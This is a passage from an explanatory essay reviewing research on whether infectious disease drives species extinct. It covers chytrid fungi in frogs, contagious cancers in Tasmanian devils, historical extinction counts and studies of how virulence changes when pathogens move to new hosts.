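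The fungus might have become milder, the frogs might have become better at fighting it, or conditions might have changed in the frogs' favour. Voyles and a different group of colleagues tested the first two possibilities in Panama, in *Shifts in disease dynamics in a tropical amphibian assemblage are not due to pathogen attenuation* (2018). Bd was as harmful as it had been almost a decade earlier, but some frog species had more effective defences than before the epidemic. It makes sense that the fungus had not become milder, because it has so many hosts that it can survive in others after killing off one frog species.

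Inherited defences take generations to spread through a population, which has to survive in the meantime. This may be why large species, which mature slowly, were less likely to recover.

Warmth can help infected frogs because Bd does badly in heat. Waddle and colleagues, in *Hotspot shelters stimulate frog resistance to chytridiomycosis* (2024), gave green and golden bell frogs in outdoor enclosures brick shelters that warmed up in the sun. The warmth helped infected frogs clear the fungus, and frogs that recovered this way were more resistant when exposed again. Naturally warm places may have protected wild frogs in the same way, but sun-warmed shelters are not much use to species that need cold mountain streams.

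The most encouraging results come from California's Sierra Nevada. Bd wiped out most of the Sierra Nevada yellow-legged frog populations it reached, but a few survived and slowly recovered, and their frogs were more resistant to infection. *Reintroduction of resistant frogs facilitates landscape-scale recovery* (Knapp and colleagues, 2024) describes moving some of these frogs to lakes where the species had disappeared. Over 15 years, the frogs established new populations at many of the sites, although Bd was still there. The paper's models suggest that many of these populations have a low risk of dying out over the next 50 years.

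This method works only if resistant frogs exist somewhere. Many threatened species survive mainly in captivity, where they are protected from the fungus and so are not evolving resistance to it. Releasing them could also harm other species. Longo and colleagues warn that very susceptible frogs can amplify the disease in the whole community, as the harlequin frogs seem to have done at El Copé.

### A second fungus

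In 2013, researchers discovered a related fungus, *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* or Bsal, in European fire salamanders. Like Bd, it probably came from Asia through the amphibian trade, and it has caused mass deaths among salamanders and newts in several European countries. *Electrolyte imbalances and dehydration play a key role in Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans chytridiomycosis* suggests that it also kills in a similar way to Bd.

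Stegen and colleagues, in *Drivers of salamander extirpation mediated by Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (2017), followed a population of fire salamanders in Belgium for two years after the first signs of infection. The population collapsed and showed no sign of recovery, and the survivors were no more resistant than before. Two years is too short to rule out a recovery, since the Costa Rican frog was missing for six. But Bsal, like Bd, produces swimming spores and can persist in less susceptible hosts, in this case newts and toads. It also produces a tougher type of spore that survives in the environment.

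Bsal has so far had a much smaller effect than Bd, and it accounted for only one of the 501 species in the 2019 count. The bigger worry is North America, which has many susceptible salamanders, a suitable climate and few restrictions on the trade. *Electrolyte imbalances and dehydration* notes that nobody had yet detected the fungus there, so keeping it out was still possible.

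## Will a contagious cancer wipe out the Tasmanian devil?

The cancer will probably not wipe out the Tasmanian devil, although biologists had good reasons to fear it would. The devil is a meat-eating marsupial that lives wild only on the Australian island of Tasmania. Since 1996, a contagious cancer called devil facial tumour disease has killed most of the population. Unlike the frog fungus, which had many other hosts, this cancer lives only in devils, so it is a good test of whether a disease can destroy the one species it depends on. In 2007 biologists forecast that it might wipe out the devil within a few decades, and enough time has passed to see how their forecasts are holding up.

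### How a cancer became contagious

A cancer normally dies with the animal it grew in. The devils' contagious cancer began in a single female devil, probably between 1982 and 1991, according to *The devil in more detail*, a review of research on the disease (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025). It started in a Schwann cell, a type of cell that wraps around nerves. The first devil died long ago, but descendants of her tumour cells are still growing in other devils.

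Devils bite each other around the head when they fight over carcasses and when they mate. A bite can carry living tumour cells into another animal, where they grow into a new tumour. The pathogen is the cancer cell itself, not a virus that causes cancer. The main evidence came in 2006, when researchers compared tumours from different devils. Tran explains in *A Hell of a Disease* that the tumours shared the same chromosomal abnormalities and did not match the animals they were growing in. If a virus had caused a new cancer in each devil, each tumour should have matched its host.

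An infected devil may look healthy for 2 to 13 months. Then a lump less than a centimetre across appears, and it can grow to more than ten centimetres within six months, according to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours*. The tumour can dislocate the jaw, which makes eating difficult, and the cancer spreads to other organs in about 65% of cases. Most devils die within six months of the first visible tumour.

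### Why devils do not reject the tumour

An animal's immune system usually destroys skin transplanted from an unrelated animal. It recognises the foreign cells largely by their MHC proteins, which sit on the cell surface and differ between individuals. A devil should reject another devil's tumour for the same reason.

The early explanation was that devils were too inbred to reject each other's tumours. A 2007 study found that the MHC genes of devils in eastern Tasmania were "functionally identical", as McCallum, Jones and colleagues (2009) report in *Transmission dynamics of Tasmanian devil facial tumor disease*. A devil's immune system might therefore mistake another devil's tumour for its own tissue.

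This explanation is incomplete because the tumour can also avoid detection by the immune system. Its cells produce much less of one main group of MHC proteins, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. With so few of these proteins on their surface, the cells might go undetected even in a devil with very different genes. Yet devils can mount an immune response to the tumour. Low genetic diversity may still make the tumour harder to detect, but nobody has shown that it is enough on its own.

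Inbreeding also seemed to rule out a recovery. Natural selection has less to act on in a species with little genetic variation, so biologists doubted that devils could evolve resistance in time.

### The extinction forecasts

Biologists doubted that Tasmanian devils fit the standard argument that a disease with one host should die out before its host does. Devils bite each other most in the mating season, so transmission could be frequency-dependent. There would then be no threshold population size below which the disease would die out before the last devils did.

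The field data seemed to confirm this. McCallum, Jones and colleagues trapped and tagged devils at six sites. Wherever the disease was well established, more than half of the two- to three-year-olds had tumours, even at Mount William in the north-east, where the population had fallen by up to 90%. If transmission had depended on density, the share of infected animals should have dropped along with the population. In the team's model, density-dependent transmission left the population at about 40% of its original size, but frequency-dependent transmission reduced it to almost nothing.

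The best-studied population lived on the Freycinet Peninsula, on the east coast, where the number of adults was roughly halving each year. McCallum, Tompkins and colleagues estimated in *Distribution and Impacts of Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumor Disease* (2007) that fewer than ten adults remained in the study area. At that rate, fewer than one would be left after four years.

That paper contains the best-known forecast for the whole species. *Managing a fatal infectious cancer in a threatened species* (McCallum and Jones, 2007), a conference abstract from a month earlier, gave a shorter one.

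| Forecast | Time allowed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Species likely to go extinct (August 2007) | 15–20 years | 2022–2027 |
| Strong possibility that the species goes extinct (September 2007) | perhaps 25–35 years | 2032–2042 |
| Local extinction at Freycinet (September 2007) | under 10 years | by 2017 |

The 2009 paper didn't set a new date, but cited the second forecast as 25 to 30 years.

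These forecasts were less certain than the dates suggest. The longer one applied only if current trends continued, and the Freycinet model depended heavily on the latent period, the time between catching the disease and being able to pass it on. The model predicted extinction if this period was 12 months, but if it was six, the population stabilised at about 15% of what the habitat could support. The researchers said they did not know which was right, though recent observations of captive devils already favoured six months.

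### What happened instead

The decline was about as bad as feared. Cunningham and colleagues (2021) combined 35 years of data and estimated that the population fell by 68%, from a peak of 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020. The disease had reached more than 90% of the devil's range and cut local densities by 82%. The 80% loss often cited in news reports and press releases is closer to the fall in local density than to the fall in the total population.

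Science News' *A highly contagious face cancer may not wipe out Tasmanian devils* gives higher totals, with a fall from about 150,000 to 25,000. McCallum, Tompkins and colleagues had already concluded in 2007 that the usual starting figure of 130,000 to 150,000 was too high. The 2020 estimate appears to be the most recent total for the whole island, so it's hard to say how many devils are alive in 2026.

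However, Storfer and colleagues report that devils persist throughout their range, so the Freycinet forecast seems to have failed. The deadline for the August 2007 forecast is close, and about 17,000 devils would have to die between 2020 and 2027 for it to come true. The 25- to 35-year forecast looks unlikely on current evidence, but its date has not yet arrived, so it could still come true.

The version of the 2007 model with the shorter latent period predicted that Freycinet would keep about 15% of the devils its habitat could support, which is quite close to the 18% left after an 82% fall in local density. The match may be partly luck, because the model described one peninsula and predicted that only about 7% of the animals would have the disease at any time.

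### Why the population did not collapse completely

Transmission turned out to depend partly on density. Cunningham and colleagues found that the disease advanced more slowly where devils were scarce. Storfer and colleagues cite two field studies that suggest why: devils with large tumours interact less with others, and after a population declines, females use smaller home ranges that overlap less. Devils still meet to mate, but other meetings become rarer. *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread* suggests that transmission is both density-dependent and frequency-dependent. Density dependence alone cannot explain why so many devils stay infected in thinned-out populations, but the survival of those populations is hard to explain if transmission depends only on frequency.

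Devils can also breed before the disease kills them. Females used to start at about two years old, but *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reports that in diseased areas roughly three times as many now breed in their first year. According to the 2009 paper, this was unlikely to help much, because most one-year-olds are not physically ready to breed. The disease kills slowly, so an infected female often lives long enough to raise a litter, and mothers are not known to pass the tumour to their young before birth or in the pouch.

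This means a long latent period now counts as a reason for survival, although it led to extinction in the 2007 model. It may well both help and harm the population. It gives mothers time to breed, but it also means that devils infected while the population was large fall ill after numbers have dropped.

Finally, the devils seem to be evolving, despite their low genetic diversity. Storfer and colleagues describe several studies that found rapid genetic change in diseased populations, including one that identified signs of selection at 186 places in the genome. These places are candidates, and nobody has shown how each one affects living devils.

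A few devils have recovered. Their tumours shrank without treatment, which happens in only about one in 60,000 to 100,000 human cancer patients. Researchers compared eight of these animals with seven whose tumours had kept growing. The two groups differed in three regions of the devil genome that contain immune and cancer genes. The researchers also found a mutation near the gene *RASL11A* in the shrinking tumours, and making that gene more active slowed the growth of tumour cells in the laboratory. Some devils may therefore have recovered because they caught a weaker tumour rather than because they had better defences. With only fifteen animals, it is hard to tell how much each explanation matters.

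### What newer simulations predict

Later models follow individual devils and let their tumours grow over time. Wells and colleagues published one in 2019, and Clement and colleagues published another in 2024 that also lets both the devils and the tumour evolve. Here are their results for 50 devil generations, or about 100 years, based on the figures in Storfer and colleagues' review:

| Outcome | Wells and colleagues | Clement and colleagues |
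|---|---|---|
| Devils die out | 21% | 23% |
| Devils and tumour both survive | 22% | 50% |
| Tumour dies out, devils survive | 57% | 27% |

Adding evolution to the model hardly changed the devils' risk of extinction. They survived in 79% of the older model's runs and 77% of the newer one's. The review gives the impression that evolution makes devils safer by comparing the 77% with 57%, a figure that leaves out the older model's runs in which devils survived alongside the tumour. Evolution did make coexistence more likely and the loss of the tumour less likely.

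That risk is still more than one in five, which is high for an outcome biologists now call unlikely. If it's roughly right, the early researchers were justified in calling extinction a real possibility. Their mistake was to project the steep decline of the first ten years over the next thirty, using models that left out evolution and allowed too little for changes in behaviour. McCallum and Jones, who made the early forecasts, also co-wrote the 2025 review that considers extinction unlikely.

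### Has the disease become stable?

In 2020 Patton and colleagues claimed to have found more direct evidence that the epidemic was slowing. They analysed the genomes of 51 tumours. Tumour cells collect mutations as they spread, so tumours that share many mutations separated recently. Researchers can use these shared mutations to build a dated family tree. Rapid branching in a given period suggests that the disease was spreading quickly then.

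Researchers concluded that each infected devil had once infected about 3.5 others, but now infected only about one. A disease spreading at this lower rate is endemic, meaning it persists at a steady level. The University of Tasmania's *Tasmanian devils may survive their own pandemic* (2020) presented the decline as strong evidence that the cancer was unlikely to wipe out the species.

Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, reanalysed the data from the 2020 paper by Patton's team and rejected its conclusion. Separating real mutations from errors requires reading each stretch of DNA many times, usually at least 30 for this kind of work. Patton's team had about nine reads of tumour DNA for the typical tumour. The critics looked for 1,311 mutations that every one of these tumours should carry, and in the typical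 tumour they could not detect 47% of them. Yet the mutation rate in the 2020 paper was about 1,300 times the critics' own estimate, and closer to that of a virus than of a mammal's cells. They concluded that most of the mutations it reported were not real.

They also objected to the choice of tumours. Both teams had deliberately collected tumours from different places, times and branches of the cancer's family tree. That is a good way to study the cancer's history, but it makes the sample unrepresentative of how the disease is spreading.

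Storfer and others replied in *Response to “No evidence that transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism”*, a 2025 preprint. They admitted filtering the data poorly, and a new analysis gave a mutation rate close to their critics' figure. But they still found that each case now leads to about one more, both in their own data and in the critics'. They also complained, fairly, that Stammnitz and colleagues had not made their own estimate of how fast the disease spreads.

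The reply deals with the mutation errors better than with the sampling. It gets the same result from the critics' data, but that is not very reassuring because the critics say those data are biased in the same way. A representative set of tumours would help settle the question, but neither team has one.

This dispute matters less than the titles suggest. The population estimates and simulations don't rely on the 2020 family tree, and Stammnitz and colleagues accept that recent models predict survival at low density. They worry that nobody knows how long the species can last at such low numbers. A stable disease could keep populations sparse indefinitely, and *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, their 2023 study, points out that sparse populations still lose animals to traffic and habitat loss.

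### Vaccines and insurance populations

A vaccine could help even if it didn't reach every devil. By a standard formula, the share that must be immune to stop a disease from spreading is 1 − 1/R0. The 2009 paper estimated R0 from how quickly the disease took hold at Freycinet and at Fentonbury, an inland site. The answer depends on the average time between one infection and the next:

| Time between infections | Freycinet: R0 | Share to vaccinate | Fentonbury: R0 | Share to vaccinate |
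|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 40% | 3.1 | 68% |
| 12 months | 2.7 | 63% | 9.6 | 90% |

(The paper gives about 30% for the first case, but its formula gives 40%.) These figures assume a vaccine that always works, and no such vaccine exists. The first vaccine tried produced a strong immune response but did not prevent tumours, so researchers abandoned it, according to The Examiner's *Researchers develop Tasmania Devil facial tumor vaccine*. In 2019 a team at the University of Tasmania began work on a vaccine that devils would eat in bait. It uses a weakened virus to train the immune system. Similar baits have helped eliminate rabies from much of Europe.

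Progress has been slow. In mid-2026 the Colossal Foundation, the charitable arm of a company that is trying to revive extinct species, announced that it would support the work. It called the bait vaccine "field-ready", which overstates its readiness, because the foundation also said that safety trials in a smaller marsupial, the fat-tailed dunnart, must come before any trials in devils. In October 2026, Green Savers' *Investigadores identificam potenciais alvos para vacina contra o cancro no diabo-da-Tasmânia* (2026) reported that researchers had identified potential vaccine targets, so the basic research is also still under way.

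Zoos and wildlife parks already breed disease-free devils as insurance populations, and conservationists have established another on Maria Island, off the Tasmanian coast, where devils had never lived. Managed breeding has reduced inbreeding in the zoos and parks, but inbreeding has not fallen on the island, where the devils choose their own mates. Together these populations seem to preserve most of the useful genetic variety found in the wild.

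Captive devils are a good safeguard against extinction, but releasing them into diseased areas might do harm. They would come from families never exposed to the tumour, so they could dilute any resistance that wild devils have evolved. They would also give the disease more animals to infect. Storfer and colleagues cite an analysis that found captive breeding and release would be very expensive and do little to increase wild numbers, and that a successful vaccine would be better value.

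### A second cancer

In 2014 routine testing revealed a second contagious cancer, according to *The Origins and Vulnerabilities of Two Transmissible Cancers in Tasmanian Devils*. It looks much like the first to the naked eye, but it arose independently, in a male devil. Researchers call the original cancer DFT1 and the new one DFT2. *Tracing the rise of malignant cell lines* reported 23 devils with DFT2, all on the d'Entrecasteaux peninsula in the south-east, but the cancer has since begun to spread north.

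DFT2 complicates any simple explanation of how these tumours escape the immune system, because its cells still display the MHC proteins that are mostly missing from the surface of DFT1 cells. It infects more males than females, possibly because females' immune systems recognise products of its Y chromosome as foreign. In the laboratory, DFT2 grew twice as fast as DFT1 and displaced it when researchers grew the two together, even when DFT2 started with only 30% of the cells. Nobody knows yet whether the same happens in wild devils.

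The forecasts of survival are mainly about DFT1. Devils have had about forty years to adapt to that tumour but hardly any time to adapt to DFT2, and resistance to one may not protect them from the other. Two contagious cancers have appeared in devils within a few decades, so the species may be unusually prone to them and could develop a third.

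## How often has disease ended a species?

Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*, linked 31 of 833 recorded animal and plant extinctions, or about 4%, to infectious disease. That count depends on guesses about species that nobody can examine any more. It also doesn't measure how likely a species is to die out once a disease has severely affected it.

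### How biologists assign a cause

The classic way to prove that a microbe causes a disease is to isolate it from a sick animal, infect a healthy animal with it, and isolate it again from that animal. Nobody can do this with an extinct species, and MacPhee and Greenwood point out that the microbe may have died out too. Biologists have to rely on eyewitness reports, museum specimens and the fate of related species.

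The count of 31 may be too low because diseases are easy to miss. McCallum and colleagues explain that a new epidemic is fairly conspicuous, but the effects of a disease that has settled at a steady level are much harder to detect. For example, people hunted the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, because they thought it killed sheep, but captive thylacines also had outbreaks of a distemper-like disease while other marsupials were falling ill. Distemper viruses are RNA viruses, so a museum skin is unlikely to preserve any trace of them, and we may never know whether disease contributed to the thylacine's extinction.

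The count may also be too high. Most extinctions have several causes, and a species can be counted even if disease was only one of them. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives nearly the same percentage but describes disease as a "contributing factor". Smith and colleagues also examined 223 critically endangered species that the international Red List described as threatened by disease. For the overwhelming majority, they found no conclusive evidence that disease was a threat. If assessors list disease as a threat to living species on suspicion, they presumably list it as a cause of past extinctions the same way.

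Some cases are hard to classify. The eelgrass limpet, a small sea snail that lived on eelgrass, died out after a wasting disease destroyed the plant on both sides of the Atlantic, but the disease did not kill the limpet directly.

Many of the cases also come from one place. MacPhee and Greenwood report that the 2006 study listed 18 losses of birds, 16 of them in Hawaii. That count includes local extinctions, so some of the 18 may not be among the 31. If one imported mosquito species made most of the Hawaiian losses possible, they are closer to a single event than to 16 independent ones.

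The count is also out of date. It predates the 2019 assessment that attributed 90 confirmed or presumed extinctions of amphibians in the wild to chytrid fungi. Adding all 90 to both totals would give 121 out of 923, or 13%, more than triple the original share. This is only a rough guide, because some of those amphibians may already be among the 833, and other causes have ended species since 2006.

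Nobody knows the true number of extinctions either. Gerlach (2026) notes in *Extinction accounts* that studies of shell collections suggest at least twice as many mollusc extinctions as the Red List records, and slugs leave no shells to study. Disease might explain a larger or smaller share of the unrecorded extinctions than of the recorded ones.

### The rats of Christmas Island

Christmas Island, in the eastern Indian Ocean, had two native rat species, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat. Collectors described them as abundant in 1887. The ship *Hindustan* probably brought black rats to the island in 1899, and by 1908 both native species seem to have been extinct. Shortly before they disappeared, people saw sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist H. E. Durham suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite that lives in the blood, and thought that fleas on the black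 rats might have carried it.

A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested skin from 21 museum specimens. Six contained trypanosome DNA, and five clearly matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of black rats. One of the six was a Maclear's rat that Durham had reported as infected. Three specimens from before 1899 contained no trypanosome DNA. The researchers called this the first verified case in mammals of a new pathogen arriving just before a species died out.

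The evidence is thinner than it sounds. Only three of the six positive results held up in both laboratories that tested the specimens, and only one of those three came from a native rat. The three early specimens were all bulldog rats, and all the later native specimens were Maclear's rats, so the comparison is between two different species. (McCallum and colleagues write that museums have both species from before and after 1899, but Wyatt and colleagues had no early Maclear's rats to test.)

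Three negative results from the early specimens would also be unsurprising if the parasite had always been on the island. It was found in 6 of the 18 later specimens, or one in three. At that rate, the chance that three specimens would all test negative is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the early specimens are only weak evidence about when the parasite arrived.

The DNA was more useful for testing another explanation, that the native rats disappeared by interbreeding with black rats. All six specimens that looked like hybrids turned out to be ordinary black rats.

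Black rats might instead have outcompeted the native rats or eaten them. Wyatt and colleagues doubt this because black rats live alongside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands. They also note that the Christmas Island shrew survived until at least 1985. The shrew is a weak comparison, since it probably competed with black rats much less than another rat would have.

Disease still seems the most likely explanation for Maclear's rat. Rats breed quickly and usually recover from setbacks, yet this species disappeared within nine years, and witnesses saw sick animals. Black rats would also have been a dangerous reservoir, because most survive *T. lewisi*. But we can't be sure that *T. lewisi* was responsible, because nobody can test how badly it affected Maclear's rat, and the black rats may have brought other infections.

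### The last snails in the zoo

The clearest case of a disease killing the last members of a species is that of *Partula turgida*, a tree snail from Raiatea in French Polynesia. Its last known members lived in a colony at London Zoo. In *Extinction of a species of land snail due to infection* (1998), Cunningham and Daszak examined the last snails after the colony crashed and found that a microscopic parasite had killed them. They believed this was the first definitive report of an infectious disease causing an extinction.

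But by then a predator had wiped out the snails in the wild. In 1974 people introduced the rosy wolf snail to Tahiti to control another pest snail, and the predator later reached Raiatea. Gerlach reports that one wolf snail can eat about 50 *Partula*-sized snails a year, while a *Partula* bears 4 to 41 young a year, depending on the species. He blames the wolf snail alone for the collapse of the wild populations.

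MacPhee and Greenwood have doubts even about the captive colony. Nobody had tested the snails when they were healthy, so the parasite may already have been there for some time. So few snails were left that something else could easily have killed them. The parasite did kill the last *Partula turgida*, but we can learn very little from the case about how dangerous a disease is to a large wild population.

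### Malaria in Hawaii's birds

At least 12 species of Hawaiian land bird disappeared around the turn of the twentieth century, about when biologists first detected avian malaria on the islands. The mosquito that spreads the disease had arrived as early as 1826. Many of the lost birds were honeycreepers, a group of finches native to Hawaii.

Nobody can test the extinct birds for malaria, so much of the evidence comes from where their relatives live. Honeycreepers used to be common in the lowlands, but several species now survive only high in the mountains. Malaria stops spreading at about 13°C, so the highest forests are too cold for it. We would expect this pattern if malaria had killed the lowland birds.

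The pattern has other possible causes, though. The birds also lost forest and had to compete with invasive species, and those problems may have been worse in the lowlands. The same mosquitoes carry avian pox, another disease that was probably introduced. The timing is also unclear. MacPhee and Greenwood date the epidemics to the early nineteenth century, when the mosquito arrived, decades before the extinctions that McCallum and colleagues connect with malaria.

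Malaria is dangerous to rare birds because mosquitoes can carry it between birds that never meet. The surviving honeycreepers also depend on a narrow band of cold forest. On the island of Hawaii, 2°C of warming would move the 13°C line above the top of the present forest. Trees might eventually grow higher up the mountain, but mosquitoes would spread there much sooner.

McCallum and colleagues cite evidence that some Hawaiian birds are evolving in response to malaria. Species that aren't evolving fast enough need protection from the mosquitoes that spread it. Controlling mosquitoes would also be a good test of the malaria explanation, because the birds should start to recover wherever the mosquitoes disappear.

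### Three meanings of "rare"

The claim that disease rarely ends a species could be an answer to three different questions:

| Question | Best available answer | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| What share of extinctions did disease cause? | About 4%, or perhaps 13% with the newer amphibian figures | Many of the causes are guesses |
| What share of pathogens that reach a new host species destroy it? | Unknown | Nobody counts the harmless ones |
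| What share of species that a disease hits hard die out? | 42% of the amphibians that chytrid fungi affected most | These fungi may be unusually dangerous |

The share of extinctions that disease causes depends on how many species die out for other reasons. If people stopped clearing forests, fewer species would go extinct and disease would account for a larger share, even if no disease had become more dangerous.

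To work out how often a new pathogen destroys its host species, we would need to know how many pathogens have reached a new host species. When a bird catches a mild virus from another species and recovers, nobody records it. If 1,000 pathogens had reached a new host species and 31 had destroyed it, the share would be about 3%. If the same 31 were out of a million, it would be about 0.003%. Biologists have identified only a small fraction of the world's bacteria, and viruses are even harder to catalogue, so we can't say which figure is closer.

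The 90 lost amphibian species are 42% of the 214 that had either disappeared from the wild or lost more than 90% of their numbers. If we include species with smaller declines, the share falls to 18%.

Other diseases seem less likely to drive a species extinct. A bacterium has killed up to 60% of all saiga antelopes, which live in central Asia, in a single die-off, but the species survived. The Tasmanian devil has survived a decline of 68%. White-nose syndrome has wiped out bats across whole regions, but no species has been lost everywhere. However, we know about these cases because biologists were able to observe them, and we are much less likely to know about a species that disease destroyed before anyone was monitoring it.

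The 4% figure doesn't measure what share of hard-hit species die out, so it can't support the reassuring view of this history, that even devastated species almost always survive. The amphibian figures are the best evidence we have of that share, and they are not reassuring. For a pathogen that has only just appeared, we would instead want to know how often new pathogens destroy their hosts, which is even harder to estimate.

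### What human survival shows

Humans have survived every natural threat so far, which suggests that the risk of extinction in a typical year was low. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. They put the risk from threats such as asteroids and volcanoes at less than 1 in 870,000 a year.

The basic reasoning is simple. If the risk of extinction is p each year, then

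chance of surviving for T years ≈ e^(−p × T)

Suppose the genus has existed for two million years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, its chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so we can be confident that the risk was lower. At the published limit of 1 in 870,000, the chance would be 10%. The limit therefore excludes any risk that would have made survival less than 10% likely.

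Our own species is much younger. If it has existed for 200,000 years, the same method gives an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Using the longer record of the genus lowers that limit, but a genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and Neanderthals and other human species did die out.

The implications of this estimate for disease are less clear. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts natural pandemics in a different category from asteroids because pandemics spread through human contact. The estimate does cover past diseases, since our ancestors survived them along with every other threat. But our ancestors lived in small, scattered groups in which a disease like measles would have died out. A new pathogen today has billions of potential hosts and can travel by plane, although we also have vaccines and hospitals. Baum similarly objected in 2023 that the estimate leaves out how old threats might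 interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

Another difficulty is survivorship bias. Only a species that still exists can look back on its own history, so it will always find that it has survived. Suppose that intelligent species evolved on 1,000 planets and each had a 1% chance of lasting as long as we have. About ten would still be alive, and all ten would have a history of unbroken survival despite the low odds.

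We can check for this bias by looking at other animals, because we can find the remains of species that died out. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives an average of about one extinction per species every million years, based on fossils. This is a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, close to the limit from the history of our genus, which suggests that humans haven't simply been extraordinarily lucky. The comparison is rough, since most species are much less widespread than we are, and the fossil record preserves some kinds of animal better than others.

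ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for it to happen. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. He finds it more plausible that a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters. We can infer little from this about engineered pathogens, which our ancestors never faced. Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 30 for the coming century.

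### From mass death to extinction

Disasters that kill a large share of humanity are much more common than one might expect from the extinction estimates. Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, and found 11 since 1500, or about two per century.

He also found that events ten times as deadly happened about a tenth as often. On that pattern, an event that kills 10% of humanity should happen about once every 500 years. If the pattern held up to 100%, human extinction would happen about once every 5,000 years. This can't be right, because a species facing that risk would have almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years, as humans have. The pattern must break down somewhere between the disasters in his data and extinction, but the data can't show where.

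Steinhardt counted 17 events in recorded history that met the 1% threshold, and only four were epidemics. Eight were famines and five were wars. These categories overlap, because the worst epidemics often struck people already weakened by famine. The list probably leaves out many early disasters. The number of events rises sharply in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and he thinks better records are a likely reason.

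It's much harder for a disease to kill the last few per cent of humanity than the first few, partly because people live in so many different places. Apart from amphibians, the best-known extinctions that biologists blame on disease involve animals from a single island or group of islands. Island species also account for more than 80% of the mammals that have died out in the past 500 years, from any cause. The closest human equivalent of Maclear's rat is an island population, such as the natives of the Bahamas, rather than the whole human species.

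## Does an unfamiliar pathogen do more harm than a familiar one?

An unfamiliar pathogen usually does no harm, because it is adapted to another species and fails to infect the new one. When it does cause illness, it tends to be deadlier than in its usual hosts. Ebola virus, for example, seems to cause little illness in bats but often kills people. There are many exceptions, though, and such pathogens often spread poorly in the new species.

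### Most newcomers fail

To infect an animal, a virus has to attach to its cells, multiply inside them and avoid its immune system. A virus that has evolved to do this in one species may fail at any of these steps in another. In *Host Phylogeny Determines Viral Persistence and Replication in Novel Hosts* (2011), Longdon, Hadfield and colleagues tested three fly viruses in 51 fly species and found that the viruses generally multiplied better in close relatives of their usual host.

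Even a successful infection may be so mild that nobody notices it. In *The Causes and Consequences of Changes in Virulence following Pathogen Host Shifts*, Longdon, Hadfield and colleagues (2015) warn that biologists probably detect only the most harmful new infections. Ebola, HIV and SARS are famous because they killed people, so they are poor evidence of how harmful a typical new pathogen is. In *Predicting the virulence of future emerging zoonotic viruses*, Alizon (2023) explains that the immune system might quickly clear a virus that is poorly adapted to humans, or might react so violently that the reaction itself is dangerous.

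The most complete list for humans is in *Bats host the most virulent—but not the most dangerous—zoonotic viruses* (Guth, Mollentze and colleagues, 2022). It covers 89 viruses that people have caught from mammals or birds since 1950, each confirmed in a patient by laboratory tests. About a third had no recorded deaths, and more than half killed fewer than 10% of the people they infected. 71% had no recorded spread from person to person, and only 15% were known to be able to circulate among people permanently. The list leaves out every virus that reached a human but failed to infect them, so the typical virus new to humans is presumably milder still.

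### Deaths in farm animals

Farm animals are useful for studying host jumps because governments report the number of cases and deaths from their diseases every year. Farrell and Davies (2018), in *Disease mortality in domesticated animals is predicted by host evolutionary relationships*, analysed 4,157 of these reports from 155 countries, covering 65 diseases in 12 domesticated mammals. They left out reports that recorded culling because it would have distorted the death rates.

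Each disease was scored by the average evolutionary distance between the sick animal's species and the other mammals the disease infects. If a parasite's other known hosts are 20 and 60 million years away from goats, its score for goats is 40 million years. The odds of death doubled for every additional 10 million years.

Doubling the odds of death less than doubles the risk. If a disease kills 10% of infected animals, the odds of death are 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, a risk of 18%, and doubling them again gives 4 to 9, or 31%. The increase must eventually slow because the risk cannot exceed 100%. The multiplier is also less certain than the paper's range of 1.99 to 2.15 suggests. That range is a 50% credible interval, so according to the model there is only an even chance that the true value lies inside it.

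Two goat diseases illustrate the pattern. The bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a score of 27 million years and kills 7% of infected goats, while rabies has a score of 162 million years and kills 98%. But rabies is a poor example of an unfamiliar disease, because it circulates constantly among dogs and kills them too. Its score is high because it infects so many kinds of mammal. The model allowed for some parasites being deadlier than others, so rabies alone should not explain the overall result. Still, evolutionary distance is only a rough substitute for unfamiliarity, because goats may have lived alongside a disease of distant relatives for thousands of years.

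Deadlier outbreaks also had fewer cases. An animal that dies quickly has less time to infect others, but vets and governments probably also work harder to stop a deadly outbreak, and it's impossible to separate these explanations using the reports. Farrell and Davies suggest that crowded farms may sustain some deadly diseases that would die out unnoticed in the wild. Death rates also varied a great deal between countries and were somewhat lower in richer ones, so they depend on how people manage a disease as well as where it came from.

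### Penguins and thrushes

A study of birds suggests the same. Galen, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Parasite-associated mortality in birds*, collected 303 records of birds that had died with blood parasites related to those that cause human malaria. They compared these records with a database of more than 81,000 examined birds to find out which species each parasite usually infects.

The birds that died tended to be more distantly related to the parasite's usual hosts than infected birds that looked healthy were. One strain, for example, was found in eleven thrushes and one Magellanic penguin, and only the penguin died. Of the 34 deadly strains with enough data, 25 leaned towards specialising in a narrow group of related host species, although only eight did so clearly.

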